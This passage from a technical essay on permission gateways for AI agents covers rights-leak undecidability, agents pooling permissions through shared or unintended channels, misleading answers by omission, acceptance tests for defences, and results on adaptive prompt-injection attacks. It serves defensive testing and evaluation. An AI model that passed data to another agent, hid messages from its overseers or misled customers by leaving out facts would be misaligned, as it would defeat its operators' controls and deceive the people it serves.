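The search ends because the application has a fixed list of tools and a limit on the number of events. Many agent platforms also let an agent create other agents and give them rights. A company might then ask whether any sequence of permitted steps could give a particular agent the right to delete the live database.

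Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands test whether certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it. The paper proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a given right can leak.

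The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. Each cell of the program's memory becomes a row, the rights in the table record what that cell contains, and each command carries out one step of the program. When the program needs more memory, a command creates another row. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the commands so that a particular right appears only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program will stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

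The theorem doesn't say that every system is undecidable. Several restricted kinds escape it.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can create new agents or objects | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Each command makes only one change to the table | Yes, but no known method is fast in every case |
| Rights spread only by the fixed rules of the take-grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |
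| An agent can pass on only rights it holds, and the gateway's list of what it may issue is fixed | Yes, by checking that list and who may receive from whom |

The second restriction is awkward in practice because no single command can both create an agent and give it a right. The take-grant model allows new agents, but a right can move only along existing links that permit taking or granting. Harrison and Ruzzo showed two years later that removing the commands that delete rights doesn't help by itself.

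The last row suits agents best because a gateway that intersects permissions at each delegation already meets its first condition. A platform that lets agents write their own rules for granting rights loses this advantage, and the company may have no reliable way to find out what its agents could eventually do.

### Several agents with separate permissions

Even when no right can leak, agents can combine the rights they already have. Suppose a personnel agent may read salary records but can't contact anyone outside the company, and a marketing agent may email outsiders but can't open those records. Both can post in a project channel. The personnel agent posts the salaries there, and the marketing agent emails them to a journalist. Neither agent has passed on a permission, so a check for leaked rights would miss the disclosure.

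Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao deliberately let agents exchange messages freely, and require the receiving agent to have its own permission for whatever it does next. Here, the marketing agent has permission to send the email. A data-flow rule could stop the email if the label "salary" followed the figures into the marketing agent's context. But the system can't determine which words a model used to write its next message, so it would have to put the same label on everything the agent writes afterwards. The agent couldn't send even a harmless newsletter until someone restarted it without the salaries.

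A simpler precaution is to treat agents that can communicate as a single agent when deciding what they may do. Together, this pair can read salaries and email outsiders, a combination the company would probably have refused to give one agent. The company can close the channel or take away one of the permissions. Closing the channel requires finding every way the agents could communicate, including ones nobody intended, such as the package service that OpenAI's agents used to leave one another messages.

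Counters for each agent miss a different kind of joint effect. If 50 agents may each send 20 emails a day, together they can send 1,000 a day to the same public official without any agent exceeding its limit. A counter for each recipient would catch this. In general, at least one counter should track each affected person or resource, such as the recipient, the bank account or the database. Such a counter also works when the agents haven't coordinated, for example when 50 customers have independently asked about the same law.

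The drawback is that one agent can use up a limit that all the others need. If a faulty agent sends the official's whole daily allowance of messages early in the day, an urgent message from another agent has to wait. The company can reserve part of the allowance for each agent, but that brings back the problem of unused shares.

### Harm through permitted messages

Suppose a shop's support agent is allowed to answer customers' questions about products. A customer asks whether a battery is safe, and the agent truthfully replies that no authority has ordered a recall. But the warehouse has just reported two fires, and the customer will probably take the answer to mean that the battery is safe. The message goes to the correct recipient, contains no secret, and keeps the agent within every budget. Checking each sentence against the facts would also miss the problem, which is that the agent left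 out the fires.

The shop could require any answer about safety to include all known incidents. That would stop this message if the gateway can read the warehouse's reports and recognise a safety question. But the agent could still hide the fires in a long list of trivial complaints. A manager who asks an agent to compare suppliers has the same problem, since the agent can choose accurate figures that favour one of them.

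A gateway can treat two cases differently only if it can observe some difference between them. Let *g* be a harmless case, *h* a harmful one, *o* what the gateway can observe and *D* its decision. If the gateway follows fixed rules, then

$$o(g) = o(h) \implies D(o(g)) = D(o(h))$$

If no system the gateway reads records the fires, the reply about the recall looks the same to the gateway whether the battery is safe or dangerous. The gateway must then allow the reply in both cases or refuse it in both. Stricter rules can't change this, and refusing at random would block the same share of replies in each case.

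The shop can give the gateway more facts, for example by having the warehouse report every fire to a database the gateway reads. It can have a person who knows about the fires approve each answer, as long as there aren't too many. Or it can restrict the agent to prepared replies and send every other question to staff. Prepared replies are the strictest option, but customers often ask questions nobody prepared for, and the shop used an agent in order to answer those. No permission system can refuse every misleading answer without also refusing some honest ones it can't distinguish from them, so if the shop wants the agent to answer freely, it has to accept that some permitted answers may mislead.

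## Testing whether the limits hold

Before anyone approves an agent for access to live servers or real money, a tester has to deliberately attack the agent's limits. Watching it work for a week isn't enough, because an agent that behaves well never pushes against its limits. The test has to run in a copy of the system that has decoy servers and accounts but the real gateway, the same kinds of credentials and the same network settings, since wrong settings caused several of the failures in 2026.

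### Six acceptance tests

| Test | What the tester does | The deployment fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile agent | Takes the agent's place, with its accounts, tools and files, and tries to cause each forbidden effect | Any sequence of permitted actions causes one |
| Routes | Tries every known route to an effect without an approval | The effect happens, or nobody has tried one of the routes |
| Changed request | Gets an approval, then changes one detail at a time or uses the approval twice | Anything other than the approved effect happens, or it happens twice |
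| Revocation | Withdraws the approval at several moments before the commit point | The effect happens after the revocation should have stopped it |
| Disconnection | Cuts off the gateway, then each service it relies on | Any effect that needs the gateway's approval still happens |
| Replay | Gives an outsider the log and asks them to reconstruct past decisions | They reach a different decision or lack a record they need |

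The tester takes the agent's place so that the result doesn't depend on how hard the model is to trick. For example, *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and tests whether the policy allows any sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal. The attack fails if the policy completely forbids a tool it needs, and succeeds if the policy allows the benchmark's own recorded attack. For the remaining cases, a second model receives the policy and the goal and searches for a sequence that works. A failed search is weaker evidence than a forbidden tool that the policy blocks the attack, because a better searcher might have succeeded.

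The tester starts from the list of routes the engineers made when they placed the gateway. The list may be incomplete, so the tester should also run the agent for a trial period and compare the provider's log with the gateway's. The deployment fails the test if a deletion appears only in the provider's log, unless somebody can trace it to a person who was allowed to make it.

He and Yu tried to reuse approvals for a different action or resource, or after the time window had expired. They don't report any attempt to break an obligation after approval. A tester could try this by sending traffic to server *r* after the gateway has approved deleting it.

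Timing makes revocation harder to test. An approval can lapse after the last check, so the tester needs a way to pause the system between that check and the write. If the company uses reservations, a revocation takes effect late by design. Before the test begins, the company then has to state the longest delay it will accept, or it could call any result a pass.

In the disconnection test, the tester should switch the gateway off, slow it down, and cut off its access to the inventory, the approval service and the log one at a time. A gateway that can't reach the inventory might treat "no answer" as "no dependencies". Requests that waited during the outage have to go through all the checks again afterwards, because the information they were based on may be hours old.

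For the replay, the tester picks decisions at random, including refusals, and someone who took no part in them reruns the stored rules on the stored facts. Auditors of He and Yu's prototype reconstructed all but nine of 10,000 decisions, and those nine failed because the researchers had deliberately removed receipts from outside services. The tester should also use the agent's account to try to alter a log entry.

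One failure is enough to reject a deployment, because code that follows fixed rules will usually let the same request through again. After a repair, the tester should repeat all six tests, since the repair can introduce a new gap.

### Reporting safety and usefulness together

A gateway that refuses everything would pass nearly all of these tests. *ActGov* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks. Whoever decides whether to deploy therefore needs five measures from the same trial.

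| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised effects | Forbidden changes that reached the service, out of all attempts to cause one |
| Legitimate tasks completed | Ordinary tasks the agent finished, both with and without an attack under way |
| Wrong refusals | Permitted requests the gateway refused, out of all permitted requests |
| Approvals per task | Requests sent to a person, divided by tasks attempted |
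| Delay | Median and 99th-percentile time from request to effect, with time spent waiting for people shown separately |

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an evaluator can miss by relying on the first measure. The paper tests Progent, a gate outside the agent that checks each tool call against rules a model writes for the task. The attack success rate, averaged over three AgentDojo applications, fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the results for the individual applications were less favorable.

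| Application | Successful attacks, without and with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0%, 1.9% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3%, 10.8% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0%, 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |

In banking, Progent stopped nine-tenths of the attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. In Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with Progent, and some of the drop in successful attacks may have occurred only because the agent did less. In the workspace application, the agent ignored the attacks even without Progent, so adding it halved the useful work without preventing any attacks. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A company might accept these tradeoffs for a banking agent but probably shouldn't for an office assistant.

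The other measures show when good results on the first two are misleading. An agent may still finish a task after several wrong refusals by finding a slower way to do it. A gateway can also avoid both unauthorised effects and wrong refusals by sending every doubtful request to a person, which only the number of approvals per task would reveal. According to @IT's Japanese news report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, Fisher (2026) warns of approval fatigue in such cases in *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

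Testers also need a rule for counting runs that crash. *ToolFence* (2026) counts a run that ends in an error as a failed task but not as a successful attack. That is reasonable, but a crash isn't evidence that the limit held either. If 30 of 100 attacks end in a crash and none of the others succeed, the tester has seen no successful attacks in 70 trials, not 100.

### What zero failures can show

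He and Yu's framework stopped all 2,400 unsafe requests, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. If each unsafe request gets through with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

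With *n* = 2,400, the limit is about 0.125%, or one in 800. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The company therefore can't rule out a rate of about 12 failures per 10,000 unsafe requests of the same kinds. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

This limit on the failure rate applies only to the mix of cases tested. Of the 2,400 requests, 300 tried to exceed an approval, so the limit for that kind of failure is about 1%. For the 200 cases with malformed evaluator output, it is about 1.5%. A company concerned mainly with one kind of failure should calculate the limit from the number of trials of that kind.

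The limit also assumes that trials are independent, but test sets often reuse the same material. Sending the same request through fixed code a thousand times provides almost no more evidence than sending it once. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao recorded no successes in InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks on an agent built on GPT-5.4, which would limit the attack success rate to about 0.28% if the trials were independent. But those attacks share only 17 distinct user tasks. If the outcome depended entirely on the user's task, the test would amount to 17 trials and the limit would be about 16%. The appropriate limit is presumably somewhere in between.

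This arithmetic also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can choose ones that don't. Suppose one unsafe request in a million gets past the gateway. A random sample of 2,400 would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. The 2,400 successes therefore put no upper limit on the failure rate against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

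### How defences fared against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make a model produce harmful content. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers who could adapt to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks let through more than 95% of adaptive ones.

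Other researchers have found a smaller gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with one small model, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The gap was 20.1 percentage points with that model and 11.5 with a second model.

The 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study worked on the model or on the text it reads. Checks in ordinary code have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the surrounding application, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But checking a response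 for secrets is probably easier than judging whether a server is still in use.

Narisetty and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack on Progent, which succeeded only 2.6% of the time, less often than the fixed attack. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because they used one weak model, eight user tasks per application and one handwritten attack, and because they build security products on the same principle as Progent. They concede that the success rate may be low as much because their attack was weak as because Progent's defence is strong.

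An adaptive attacker who can't get past the code may target whatever supplies the code's rules. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), adaptive attacks never succeeded when the researchers supplied the right policy for each task. When a language model selected the policy, they succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios but in none of the other three applications. The tester should therefore let the attacker try to influence the rules and the facts as well as the agent.

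A test should also state how many attempts the attacker gets, because the success rate for a single attempt can badly understate the risk. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows ten rounds of attempts, and a real attacker may have many more. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, where attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

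In an acceptance test, the attacker should know the rules, read the gateway's code and see the outcome of every attempt. If the attack fails, the company can report who tried, for how long and with how many attempts, but it can't turn that into a percentage.

### Official guidance in 2026

In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in NIST's draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to revoke an agent's keys, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and how to keep tamper-proof logs. The draft sets no requirements. It deals mainly with agents inside a company and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

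More than 600 responses followed, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. They would give every agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet all ten, and it plans a practical guide.

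*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the broadest document. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released it on 1 May, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the partners. The agencies recommend deciding afresh whether to authorise each request, using short-lived credentials for high-impact actions and regularly trying to get around the safeguards. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve something.

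*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though companies that deploy such agents can also use it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection. A company that built its tests around that definition could overlook prompt injection.

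None of these documents binds anyone. A company that chose to follow them would find some support for each of the six tests.

| Test | Closest recommendation in the joint guidance of May | Closest recommendation from NIST's work in October |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile agent | Assess regularly whether the agent can bypass safeguards | Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations |
| Routes | Run penetration tests and apply controls wherever information enters or leaves | Send permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway |
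| Changed request | Require signatures on authorised commands | Keep what an agent may do separate from what it tries |
| Revocation | Verify authorisation at each request | Keep access temporary and revocable |
| Disconnection | Fail safe by default, and try chaos testing, which means breaking parts of the system on purpose | Be able to block or terminate agent activity quickly |
| Replay | Keep comprehensive logs that agents can't write to | Keep a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter |

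Only the hostile-agent, route and disconnection tests match a test in the joint guidance. For the other three, the guidance describes properties, which a company could claim to have without ever trying to change an approved request or revoke a permission halfway. The guidance also sets no pass mark for any of the tests.

The agencies' recommendation that agents keep partial functionality when something fails could conflict with the disconnection test. Keeping partial functionality is sensible for reading a product catalogue, but if an agent can still perform deletions during a gateway outage, the deployment should fail the test.

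The agencies also say that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That seems right for adaptive attacks but too pessimistic for the rest, because a tester can find out whether a server disappears while the gateway is off.

They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that deletes live servers, even if it passed every test. But the same document recommends human approval before an agent deletes critical records, so they evidently expect some organisations to allow such deletions.
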